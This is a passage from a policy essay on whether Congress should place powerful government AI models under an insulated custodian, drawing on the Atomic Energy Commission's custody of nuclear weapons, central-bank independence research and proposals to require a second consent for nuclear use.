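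Goldsmith also pointed out that discussion among agencies brings up facts the president didn't know, and a model that only predicted his opinion could lose them. A sensible president might therefore want some models to imitate an expert cabinet secretary instead. Rozenshtein thought this would still increase presidential control. He accepted that the government probably can't build the whole system within three to five years, but thought a program to score asylum applications would be easy to build. He said that for lawyers who study the presidency, even a 10 percent increase in the president's power would be a very large change.

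Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that a president would gain more from a single model in the Oval Office that gathers information from the whole government and advises him on decisions than from a system that conveys his wishes to subordinates. Most existing restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not follow. Both systems could exist at once. The president would then learn what his subordinates know and they would learn what he wants, which would remove two of the reasons officials can act independently today.

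O'Keefe and colleagues worry that replacing human employees with AI would remove safeguards those employees provide. They do not consider a stronger executive harmful in itself, and greater efficiency would have benefits. But a human official may refuse an unlawful order because employment law protects the refusal, because a later administration might prosecute, or because the order is repugnant. Others talk to reporters, as happened with the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. AI systems have none of these incentives by default, and the government would build them to keep its secrets.

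Protecting a custodian's job would do little about this if the staff were software that took instructions from the White House. Congress would also have to protect the system's instructions, access rules and logs. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could build government AI to report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with court orders. That would restore some of the lost resistance, but Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that nobody is sure how to make AI follow the law.

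Goldsmith then asked why anyone should object if the AI does obey the law, since voters elect the president, not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein suggested imagining the same power in the hands of the other party. He also conceded that the dispute eventually becomes about what democracy requires.

### When only the government has the best model

Secrecy and unequal access create another danger, which depends on how much more capable the government's AI is than everyone else's. Robert Wright described this danger in his newsletter, Nonzero, in July 2026. While Trump's restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 was in force, the public could use neither that model nor the stronger Mythos, but the administration still had Mythos.

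A president in that position could run fake social media accounts that the public's weaker tools fail to detect. He could also use the model to search public records for patterns that expose his opponents' private lives. If journalists and opposition parties had the same model, they could use it to look for the fake accounts. Wright had no evidence that Trump had done any of this, and the public regained access to Fable 5 within weeks.

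Wright nevertheless thought the restriction might have been justified, because someone who got around Fable's safeguards could have used it to design a biological weapon. He concluded that AI will be too dangerous to leave uncontrolled and will give dangerous power to whoever controls it. He wanted Congress to help design the limits on that power.

Insulated custody alone would still leave the public with the weaker model, but the custodian could let courts, congressional investigators and independent auditors use the system under supervision. They could then check the executive's work with equally good tools. Each additional user adds an opportunity for theft or misuse, so letting them send questions to the model would be safer than giving them copies.

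### Making promises credible

A different argument for insulation comes from economics. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and workers accept modest raises because they believe it. The government could then boost employment for a while by breaking its promise and creating more money, which is especially tempting before an election. Workers who expect this will demand larger raises from the start, and the country may end up with high inflation and no additional jobs. Economists call this a credible-commitment problem. A government can reduce it by giving control of the money supply to a central bank whose governor it can't easily dismiss.

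A president who holds a powerful AI model has a similar problem. He might promise developers that the weights they hand over for testing will never reach a competitor, or promise citizens that agencies will not use the model to watch them. But he or his successor can revoke the order behind either promise at any time. Companies that expect this will share less, so the government will learn less about the dangers of their models. These promises are more believable if the model is held by a custodian who must follow a statute and the president can't fire the custodian for following it.

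Evidence from central banks supports the idea but also suggests that legal protection alone is not enough. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the central-bank laws of 72 countries over four decades. They found that banks with more legal independence had lower inflation in industrial countries, but found no such relationship in developing countries.

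So they also measured how often each bank's governor changed, as a sign of its actual independence. Iceland averaged 0.03 changes a year, or about one every 33 years. Argentina averaged 0.93, so a typical governor lasted about 13 months. In developing countries, turnover was a better guide to inflation than the law was. Turnover is an imperfect measure, because a governor who always does what the government wants may also keep the job for decades.

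Later research found a similar gap between law and practice. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti's *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies* (2001) studied 26 former socialist countries, many of which had given their new central banks strong legal protection. That protection was unrelated to inflation in the early stages of economic reform and was associated with lower inflation only where reform had gone far enough and lasted. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* presents a newer dataset, covering 154 countries from 1972 to 2017, that shows a general movement toward greater independence. The dataset tracks how central banks are designed, so it doesn't show how often governments get their way informally.

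Even where central bank independence and low inflation go together, independence may not be the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that countries that already want economic stability may be the ones that create independent banks. It also finds that some results seem to depend mainly on whether the bank is allowed to finance the government. In the 1992 index, limits on lending to the government count for half the score, while the rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal count for a fifth. For AI, a clear legal ban on certain uses may therefore matter more than the custodian's job security.

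Besides the Federal Reserve's special legal position, secrecy weakens the comparison between central banks and weapons custodians. Anyone can check a central bank's performance against published inflation figures, but the public can't see whether the custodian of a secret model is keeping a promise. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, writes that delegation to bodies like central banks works because those who delegate can monitor the body, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost's subject is giving authority to a superintelligent AI, but a human custodian who works in secret is also hard to monitor. A custodian of weapons would need inspectors with access to the records, and Congress would need a way to end the arrangement.

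A custodian who can refuse to release a weapon makes a country's promise not to strike first more believable. But the custodian may also weaken deterrence, because an enemy may doubt that the country would retaliate. A government that wants both its promise and its threat to be believed needs different rules for striking first and for retaliating.

### Following voters more closely

In most of the previous arguments, insulation reduces democratic control somewhat. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that a moderate amount of insulation can make policy more democratic. He assumes that presidents respond to voters while agencies don't, that agencies have no special expertise, and that the only goal is to give the majority what it wants. These assumptions all favor presidential control, yet voters in his model still do best with some insulation.

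A dangerous capability might be safer outside one person's control because presidents can be wrong every time even if they are right on average. Stephenson compares two archers. One always misses by ten inches, half the time to the left and half to the right, so his average shot is a bull's-eye. The other always lands two inches to the right and is clearly the better shot. Similarly, presidents of the two parties tend to miss the typical voter's position on opposite sides, and voters have to live with each miss while it lasts.

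The model treats policy as a point on a line. The president wants *p*, and the agency would choose *b* if left alone. The president can move the agency, but doing so takes time and political capital, and each further step costs more than the last. Insulation, written β, runs from 0 (full presidential control) to 1 (full independence). The president chooses the policy *x* that minimizes

(*x* − *p*)² + [β/(1 − β)] (*x* − *b*)²

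The first term is the president's dissatisfaction with the policy, and the second is the cost of moving the agency. The solution is a weighted average:

*x* = (1 − β)*p* + β*b*

For example, imagine a scale from 0 to 100 for how freely agencies may use a secured AI model to search citizens' records. The typical voter wants 50. Half of presidents are cautious and want 40, and the other half are permissive and want 60. The custodian is even more cautious and wants 30.

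| Insulation (β) | Policy under a cautious president | Policy under a permissive president | Average distance from 50 | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 54 | 8 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 45 | 10 | 125 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 400 |

With insulation of 0.2, voters do slightly worse under the cautious president but much better under the permissive one. The custodian has the greatest effect on the president who disagrees with her most, so policy varies less from one president to the next. Any more insulation gives the custodian's own bias too much weight.

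Stephenson's formal model uses squared distance, which counts large errors more heavily. The best level of insulation is then

β = σ² / (σ² + *d*² + ρ²)

Here σ² measures how far presidents typically stray from the voters, *d* is the distance between the custodian and the voters, and ρ² measures how much the voters' wishes may change after Congress designs the institution. In the example, the value is 100 / (100 + 400 + 0), or 0.2. It would rise to about 0.69 if presidents were more polarized, wanting 20 or 80. It would fall to about 0.04 if a single interest had captured the custodian, so that she wanted 0. The value also falls when circumstances change quickly, which is consistent with the argument for letting the president act alone in an emergency.

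Stephenson's model treats insulation as a partial substitute for public scrutiny, so secrecy strengthens the case for insulation. Voters who can't easily watch the president gain more from a custodian who resists him. But they also have less reason to watch a president whose influence is limited, so insulation may weaken scrutiny further.

The model supports making presidential control harder but still possible, for example by requiring the president to put orders in writing, wait a day or notify Congress. It does not support giving a custodian an absolute veto. It also assumes ordinary policy disagreements, in which presidents err in both directions and another election always follows. It therefore doesn't cover a president who uses an AI model to prevent that election, or a nuclear war.

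Stephenson also considers what happens when a president's influence outlasts his term. Insulation makes it harder for a president to change an agency, but it also makes his changes harder for his successor to reverse. This can favor less insulation when agencies start out far from what voters want or when voters' wishes change quickly. If a president installed a loyalist as custodian of a secured AI system, the protection Congress designed to restrain him would keep the loyalist in place under the next president.

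## What happened when Congress gave nuclear weapons to a civilian commission?

Congress has once before given a dangerous capability to civilians whom the president could not dismiss at will. The new five-member Atomic Energy Commission took over every American atomic bomb at the end of 1946 and gave the last of its finished weapons to the armed forces in 1967. No president fired a commissioner to get the weapons, and Congress never voted to end civilian custody.

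### The terms of the 1946 Act

The May-Johnson bill, the first before Congress, would have let serving officers sit on the agency's board and run its daily operations. President Harry Truman urged Congress to support it in October 1945 (National WWII Museum, *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). Scientists campaigned against it, and Congress and eventually Truman rejected it because it gave the military too much power (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). A bill by Senator Brien McMahon replaced it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, thinks it was not entirely fair to call May-Johnson a military bill. The bill's critics expected military control to bring a thoughtless arms race and to bypass democracy.

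The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a commission of five full-time members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and chose the chairman. After a first term of two years, members would serve staggered five-year terms, with the usual protection against removal without cause. The general manager, who ran the agency day to day, had no such protection.

The commission owned all the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs) and nearly all the plants that produced it. Nobody else could make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without its authorization. The ban applied to every "person," which the Act defined to include other agencies of the U.S. government, so it covered the Army as well as private citizens.

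The armed forces still had a say through a Military Liaison Committee of representatives from the War and Navy Departments. The commission had to consult the committee on anything the committee thought relevant to military uses. If the committee objected to a decision, either department's secretary could take the matter to the president, "whose decision shall be final."

Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," and every bill on atomic energy went through the committee. The committee could also subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts.

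The most important clause for custody, in section 6, allowed the president to order the commission to hand weapons over to the military for any use he thought national defense required. It did not limit how many weapons he could transfer or for how long, and he needed nobody else's agreement. The president also decided how many bombs the commission could build, because it needed his express consent at least once a year to build them.

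### The argument of 1948

The military asked for some of the bombs in December 1946, before the commission had begun work, and the commission put off answering. *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, Wainstein's 1975 study of nuclear command, traces the dispute from that point. At first it involved few weapons. When Truman learned the size of the stockpile in April 1947, it held about 13 bombs, none assembled.

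The fullest account of the next two decades is the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The Pentagon has since declassified part of it. In November 1947, the general who chaired the Military Liaison Committee told David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, that the armed services needed actual custody of finished bombs to be ready to use them at all times.

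General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the services' joint atomic weapons organization, set out their case the following spring. He argued that crews could not rely on a bomb in battle unless they had already handled, assembled and repaired it. He also appealed to unity of command, writing that authority should run "straight and clean from the Commander-in-Chief" to the units that fight. If two masters controlled one function, he warned, confusion might keep somebody from acting. His objection to the commission's role is close to Hamilton's objection to an executive council.

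Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, answered that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to look after, and that scientists who inspected them regularly could find ways to improve them. Lilienthal agreed, but his main objection was political. He held that the bomb was a unique instrument with worldwide consequences, and that the 1946 Act dealt with the president's constitutional prerogatives. He suspected that the services were pressing a technical question about storage partly to settle whether the country would use the bomb and on what targets.

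Lilienthal had other motives too. According to Wellerstein, Lilienthal's journals show that he was convinced the military was far too eager to use the bomb, and that he was determined to establish a strong position for the new agency in its first years. Wanting a strong agency is an ordinary bureaucratic interest, and a reason to discount some of what he said about efficiency.

The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, and Truman sent bombers to Europe without atomic bombs. On July 21, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked him to order the stockpile transferred to the military. Truman refused. Lilienthal's diary for that day quotes him saying that the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people" and is not for military uses. Three days later Truman publicly called custody "the proper function of the civil authorities." His formal reply to Forrestal cited public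 policy, the connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. But he had told Forrestal that he might reconsider, perhaps after the fall elections.

Truman had thus turned down an argument for unity of command under the president. He had good reason to, because custody outside the military chain of command strengthened his control. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that the military could not use weapons it did not possess, so civilian custody in practice kept the decision to use them with the president.

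### How the weapons changed hands

The Act gave a civilian commission custody of the bombs, but by 1950 the commission was already relying on the military to help guard, inspect and maintain them because it had too few staff to do so alone. At a storage site code-named Baker, 11 commission employees worked beside about 500 military personnel.

The nuclear core of the early bombs was a separate capsule, so the first transfers to the military could leave it out. In June 1950 Truman gave the armed services 90 bomb assemblies, without cores, for training. After the Korean War began that month, he let them store more assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to fly them out.

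Complete weapons followed in 1951. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked President Truman for some. Gordon Dean, by then the commission's chairman, somehow found out and called the White House. Truman met with him on April 6 and said he had already decided to approve the request. Nine weapons went to Guam. At least one commissioner had come to consider the commission's custody "an empty concept."

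In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule that the Defense Department would hold all weapons kept overseas and as many at home as readiness required, though the president would still have to authorize their use. He barely applied the rule, and *The President and the Bomb* reports that he only ever released nine complete weapons.

Dwight Eisenhower went much further. In June 1953 he approved sending cores overseas to match assemblies already there. In August 1954 Congress rewrote the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* but left the president's power to order deliveries essentially unchanged. That December Eisenhower accepted a plan to spread weapons among bases at home and abroad.

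Eisenhower made an exception in 1955 for weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly 40 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. These stayed in the commission's custody even at military bases, so the commission had to post civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships. The custodians depended largely on military networks to communicate with their own agency. The Joint Chiefs complained that the arrangement slowed their forces down, and a practice alert in June 1955 had already shown serious delays in the emergency transfer procedure.

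In April 1956 Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of all finished weapons to the military in a defense emergency. Certain military commanders could declare such an emergency themselves. The commission then began appointing the commanding officers of ships and bomber bases as its custodians, so officers who might have to use the bombs also guarded them for the agency that was supposed to keep them out of military control.

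Eisenhower gave up this fiction in February 1959 and transferred all the dispersed weapons to the Defense Department. The commission kept part of a reserve, but the reserve's share of the growing stockpile shrank every few years. In July 1966 the commission's own chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing over the remainder, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson gave the order in February 1967, and the two agencies signed the final agreement in March.

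| Date | Weapons in the stockpile | Share held by the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1947 | 13 | None |
| January 1953, end of Truman's presidency | About 1,000 | About 1 percent |
| 1959, after Eisenhower's February order | About 12,300 by midyear | About 82 percent |
| January 1961, end of Eisenhower's presidency | More than 18,000 | About 90 percent |
| Fiscal year 1966 | About 30,000 | About 94 percent |
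| After March 1967 | More than 30,000 | All finished weapons |

The figure for January 1953 counts only complete weapons. Wellerstein earlier estimated a few dozen, which would still leave the commission with more than 95 percent.

### Why civilian custody eroded

The demand for readiness did the most to weaken civilian custody. In 1948 the head of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber force, warned that it could take five days to get a single atomic bomber off the ground and 30 days to mount an attack by a full bomber group. Most of that delay came from the complexity of the bomb and a shortage of assembly crews, and civilian custody added little to it. By the 1960s commanders expected to have only minutes to respond to an attack. A civilian who had to release each warhead would then have been the slowest part of the system, and an enemy might have destroyed the weapons before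 he finished.

Weapon design changed too. Engineers stopped using removable capsules and built the nuclear material into sealed weapons, so nobody could hold the core separately. The services mounted warheads on missiles that stood ready to launch. Wellerstein warns against treating the design change as an independent cause, because designers could have kept the parts separable if the government had still cared enough about civilian custody to ask them to.

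The dispersal of the weapons made the commission's job even harder, because it could plausibly watch a few sites in the United States but not hundreds around the world. Later commissioners also lost interest in the dispute over custody, either because they trusted the military more than Lilienthal had or because they thought the dispute no longer mattered.

These pressures would not have ended civilian custody if the law had required Congress to approve each transfer or had capped the number of weapons the services could hold. But a president could respond to each new crisis with another letter ordering a transfer. Each letter changed too little to look like the end of civilian custody, so opponents never had an obvious moment to resist.

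Feaver's *Guarding the guardians*, a political scientist's history of custody policy, distinguishes assertive control, in which civilians keep direct control of the weapons themselves, from delegative control, in which they leave the weapons with the military and rely on it to follow orders. *Guarding the guardians* dates the origin of assertive control to 1945–1947, its first breach to 1950–1952, and the change to delegative control to 1953–1958. Assertive control then returned from 1959 to 1962, the same years in which the commission was losing most of its stockpile. Civilians were therefore regaining control without regaining custody, partly through the locks described in the next section. The Pentagon's custody history similarly concludes that the department won custody of the weapons but soon lost the struggle to control them.

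Civilian custody may have been worth having while it lasted. Wellerstein suspects that treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon in the early years could have been disastrous, especially in the crises over Europe and China. This is a counterfactual judgment, and Truman's own aversion to the bomb may have done as much as the commission's custody to keep it from being treated that way. But custody suited that aversion, because any use of the bomb had to begin with a request to the president.

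### Did the removal clause ever matter?

The clause that protected commissioners from dismissal seems never to have constrained a president's decisions about custody. Truman had no reason to remove Lilienthal in 1948 because the two agreed. In 1951, when Truman wanted something the commission had not recommended, he simply ordered it.

The removal clause protected a commissioner who disagreed with the president, but it probably would not have protected Dean if he had refused that order. Section 6 gave the decision to the president, so keeping the bombs would have meant defying a lawful direction. Truman could have called this neglect of duty, which was grounds for dismissal under the Act.

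A president could also change the commission without firing anybody. Once the staggered terms were running, one of the five ended each year, so he could appoint a majority within three years. The Act also set no fixed term for serving as chairman.

Protection from removal may have made commissioners more willing to speak up. Lilienthal held his position when the Secretary of Defense and all the service chiefs opposed him, and the disagreement went to Truman with both sides' reasons. But he could do this chiefly because he did not work for the Secretary of Defense. The head of a separate civilian department could have done the same while serving at the president's pleasure, as long as the president wanted to hear the disagreement.

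The Act therefore insulated the weapons from the military but left them fully available to the president. Defenders of unitary executive theory could object to the removal clause on principle, but the history of custody offers little evidence that it weakened any president's control. Nor can defenders of insulation claim that history as a success for job protection, because it includes no case in which a president wanted the capability for a bad purpose and the custodian had a legal right to refuse, which is the case they care about most.

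### The Joint Committee as an overseer

Congress's own committee outlasted the commission as a check, partly because Congress extended the committee's authority to the Defense Department when the armed forces began to take custody of the weapons. A 1954 amendment required the department, like the commission, to keep the committee fully informed. The committee also influenced programs. In late 1959 it asked for a delay in one involving the Genie, a nuclear rocket for interceptor aircraft, and the program ran out of money the following summer.

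The committee's best-known investigation concerned American nuclear weapons in Europe. U.S. law required the United States to keep custody of these weapons, even those meant for allied forces. Officials had assured Congress in 1958 that the nuclear parts would stay separate from aircraft and missiles. At the end of 1960, a subcommittee led by Representative Chet Holifield toured the bases and found complete American weapons aboard allied planes on alert. NATO's supreme commander had decided on this practice in January 1960 and put it into effect by July, but nobody had told the committee.

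Holifield's group reported that the arrangement might be illegal and that the Defense Department had broken its duty to keep Congress informed. It recommended locks for all the weapons in NATO Europe. The report reached Washington in early 1961, as the new Kennedy administration was reviewing the country's defenses. The Pentagon's history suggests that the report may have been the decisive blow against the military's control of the weapons.

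The committee had to cross the Atlantic to get information that the law already entitled it to have. Still, it had the staff and expertise to recognize a problem, and it was able to get a new president to pay attention even though it had no power to hold weapons or veto an order to use them.

### An atomic energy commission for AI?

Some people who want the government to take charge of AI have used the commission as a model. Charles Jennings, who had worked at a commercial AI laboratory affiliated with Caltech, called for federal ownership in Politico's *There's Only One Way To Control AI* (2023). *What AI nationalization could really look like* describes his proposal for a "Humane AI Commission" based loosely on the Atomic Energy Commission.

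Critics have mostly attacked the commission's record as an industrial manager. OODA Loop, a technology and security publication, calls it a cautionary tale against nationalization and prefers market-driven experimentation under light regulation. The National Interest (2025) bases its argument on the 1954 Act, which let private companies commercialize nuclear technology under federal supervision. Both address who should develop a technology but leave open who should hold the most dangerous examples of it.

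In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) argues that the comparison between AI and atomic fission quickly fails, but that institutions inherited from the wartime bomb project could still help with AI. The comparison fails in several ways on custody.

The most obvious difference between the 1946 case and frontier AI is ownership. In 1946 the government had already built the bomb industry, so Congress mainly had to move it from one agency to another. The few private owners of fissionable material were entitled to compensation. The commission decided how much, and an owner who thought the offer too low could take half of it and sue for the rest. An AI commission would have to start by taking the model weights, which are the most valuable property of large companies, or else leave the weights with the companies and supervise from outside.

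The delivery clause would also work differently for model weights. When Truman sent nine weapons to Guam, the commission kept the other several hundred and knew where the nine had gone. It took 16 more years of such orders to empty its vaults. With model weights, one such order would end exclusive custody. A law about delivering "quantities" makes no sense for a computer file, so Congress would have to regulate copying and access instead.

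The need for aircraft to deliver the bomb also divided power over it. The commission held the bombs and the Air Force held the bombers, so neither could launch a nuclear attack alone. An AI model needs no delivery vehicle, so an AI commission would be more dangerous than the nuclear one if its members misbehaved. Congress would have to divide power deliberately, and could recreate some of the earlier division by giving the model's weights to one body and the computers to another.

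Custody should be easier to preserve for AI in one respect. A bomber crew had to have the bomb on board, and that need drove nearly every transfer from 1951 on. A military unit can use a model over a network while the weights stay in the custodian's data center. Readiness is therefore a much weaker argument for handing over the weights, except to ships, aircraft and other forces that might lose their connection. But custody also matters less if the Pentagon can send the model any instruction it likes.

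Some of the pressures that weakened civilian custody of nuclear weapons would return. If a model were built into an air-defense system that reacts in milliseconds, nobody could withhold it during a crisis without disabling the system, just as nobody could withhold one part of a sealed warhead on a missile. Engineers and their customers would decide whether to build such systems, probably long before Congress noticed that the decision affected custody. A commission short of technical staff might also rely on the agencies using its models to guard those models, as the Atomic Energy Commission relied on ship captains to guard weapons. Oversight would be harder than it was for Holifield, who could find a bomb under an airplane's wing by visiting the base. The only visible evidence that a model had been used improperly would be records that the user may control.

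Even the agencies that inherited the commission's work have lost independence. Its weapons program passed to another agency in 1974 and three years later to the Department of Energy, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. Its regulatory work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress meant to be independent. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, executive orders in 2025 put that commission's rulemaking under the supervision of the White House budget office and required it to set shorter deadlines for licensing reactors and to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about limits on radiation exposure. Trump made these changes by directing how the agency works, so a statute that protected only its members' jobs would not have prevented them.

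## Who may order the use of nuclear weapons, and can Congress require a second consent?

Civilian custody of finished warheads ended in 1967, but Truman's rule that only the president may order their use, known as sole authority, still stands. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he forbade the Army to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. In September 1948, two months after he refused to hand the stockpile to the armed forces, the National Security Council adopted a policy paper called NSC-30. It required the military to plan for atomic war but reserved the decision for "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required," as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. This was meant to keep the decision away from the generals. NSC-30 did not address whether the president should need anyone else's agreement.

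Whether Congress may change the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons depends partly on where that authority comes from. A Congressional Research Service primer on nuclear command calls it inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists attributes it largely to policy tradition. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) says it also reflects statutes, including the clause that let Truman order weapons out of the Atomic Energy Commission's vaults. Congress can amend a statute or override a tradition. Even an inherent power may yield to a statute, unless the power is also preclusive.

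### Permission in advance

If only one person can order retaliation, an enemy might prevent it by killing him or cutting his communications. In May 1957 Eisenhower authorized certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons on their own if an attack left no time to get a decision from him. Officials finished the detailed instructions in 1959. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach him could start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the arrangement in place. Lyndon Johnson narrowed it in 1968, so that commanders could no longer answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

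The government kept these delegations secret for decades, and the public does not know whether similar ones exist today. The secret delegations weaken the democratic argument for sole authority. Voters believed that one elected person would make the decision, and they could not judge Eisenhower's choice of deputies because they did not know he had delegated the authority.

### From the president to the crew

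The Congressional Research Service describes how a president would order a nuclear strike today. If sensors detected an attack, the president would join an emergency call with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other senior officers, who would explain his options. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football," a case that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president would choose one, or ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare another if time allowed. He would then prove his identity with codes from a card he carries, and Strategic Command would carry out the order. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule him.

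The crews check the message they receive against codes locked in their own safe. In the underground capsules that control Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn keys at the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally the missiles launch immediately only if a second capsule sends the same command. Crews call that command a "vote," but their duty is to cast it for any authentic order.

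The keys enforce the two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. Each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule protects against a single deranged, careless or bribed person.

Permissive action links are coded locks built into nuclear weapons that prevent them from arming until someone enters the right code. Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons with NATO forces in Europe, where Holifield's subcommittee had found bombs aboard allied planes. A thief or a rogue pilot could still take a locked bomb but would have great difficulty detonating it. The locks thus let the government separate custody from use, since a unit can guard a weapon without being able to fire it.

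Both safeguards establish that an order is genuine, but neither requires anyone to judge whether it is wise. The two-person rule covers every step except the first, where the president decides alone. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took the position that he did not need to know, removed him from the course and later discharged him.

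Officers must refuse an unlawful order, which gives them some room to resist. But according to the primer, doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal. It cites Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command. When a senator asked him in 2017 what would happen if a commander told the president that he was not ready to proceed, Kehler replied that he did not know exactly.

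### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have reportedly tried on two occasions to add a check that the law did not provide. The first was in August 1974, during Richard Nixon's last days in office. Newspapers reported that month that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had watched to make sure no order reached military units outside the normal chain of command. Schlesinger later confirmed that he had taken precautions.

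It is less certain whether Schlesinger's instructions covered nuclear weapons. According to later accounts, he told commanders to check any nuclear order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, but no written instruction has been found. Ordinary military orders already passed through the secretary of defense, so if Schlesinger asked only for that, he was largely restating the law. But if he required his own approval for a nuclear launch, he claimed a power that no law gave him.

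The second case is better documented. On January 8, 2021, two days after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi told her colleagues she had asked General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about precautions against an unstable president ordering a nuclear strike. Milley met that day with the officers who would handle such an order and reviewed the procedure with them. According to *Peril*, a 2021 book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, he told them that he must be involved and had each confirm that they understood.

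Milley did not deny the meeting, but he denied trying to insert himself into the chain of command. In a memorandum to Congress that September, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes, he described himself as part of the "chain of communication," an adviser who would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed." By that account, he had only reminded people of the rules. But when the country's top general tells officers that nothing should happen without him, they may think they need his permission.

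Defenders of civilian control have reason to worry about both Schlesinger and Milley, but more about Milley, because he was a general and Schlesinger was a civilian. If one general can decide that a president is too unstable to obey, another can reach the same decision because he dislikes the president's policy, and the public may learn of it only from a book.

The episodes should not reassure critics of sole authority either. Each depended on one official's nerve and his subordinates' cooperation. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley faced an actual launch order, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked. A president who learned of such an arrangement could dismiss the official responsible. Trump had fired his defense secretary, Mark Esper, two months before Milley's meeting, and in February 2025 he fired Milley's successor. Yet people still count on informal restraint. Slovic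 and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, appealed to officials as well as legislators during the war with Iran.

### Proposals for a second consent

That war has made the debate more urgent. On April 7, 2026, Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran met his demands, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) called on Congress to intervene. On April 23 he ruled out using nuclear weapons there, the Council for a Livable World reported. In late October more than 200 groups still asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026).

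Most proposals concern first use, meaning a nuclear strike before an enemy has made one. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to give the second consent. Markey's Senate bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would bar federal spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and the declaration expressly authorized one.

The bill's definition of first use contains another check. A strike counts as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies has taken place. Under the 2017 version, the president would have decided this himself. The new wording would leave that judgment to the two officials, though the president could replace either of them. Read literally, it would also forbid the president to retaliate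 while enemy missiles were still in the air.

Representative Scott Peters's bill, H.R. 3564, would require the secretary of defense to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez's *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (2026). The certification could come no more than seven days before the strike. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview* lists exceptions for a declared war, a confirmed nuclear attack and a launch on warning. The secretary could consent within minutes, but the president could dismiss a secretary who refused.

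The vice president would be harder to remove, because voters elect the vice president and the president cannot dismiss one. In 2018 the physicists Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed requiring the agreement of both the vice president and the speaker of the House, the next two people in line for the presidency. But a vice president usually owes the job to the president, so the speaker would be more independent, especially when the opposing party controls the House.

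Others have suggested requiring the consent of a small committee of congressional leaders. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president, so a committee's refusal would probably have no legal force. Congress could avoid this problem by banning first use and arranging a fast vote of both houses to lift the ban, but that process would lose much of the speed that made a committee attractive.

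The mildest reform would be to require only notice. Representative Elissa Slotkin's *H.R. 8902* (2022) would have required the secretary of defense to tell congressional leaders about an order to use nuclear weapons before carrying it out, where practicable. They could have protested the order but not stopped it.

None of these proposals is law. The Markey, Lieu and Peters bills were still in committee in mid-2026 and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

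### The constitutional argument

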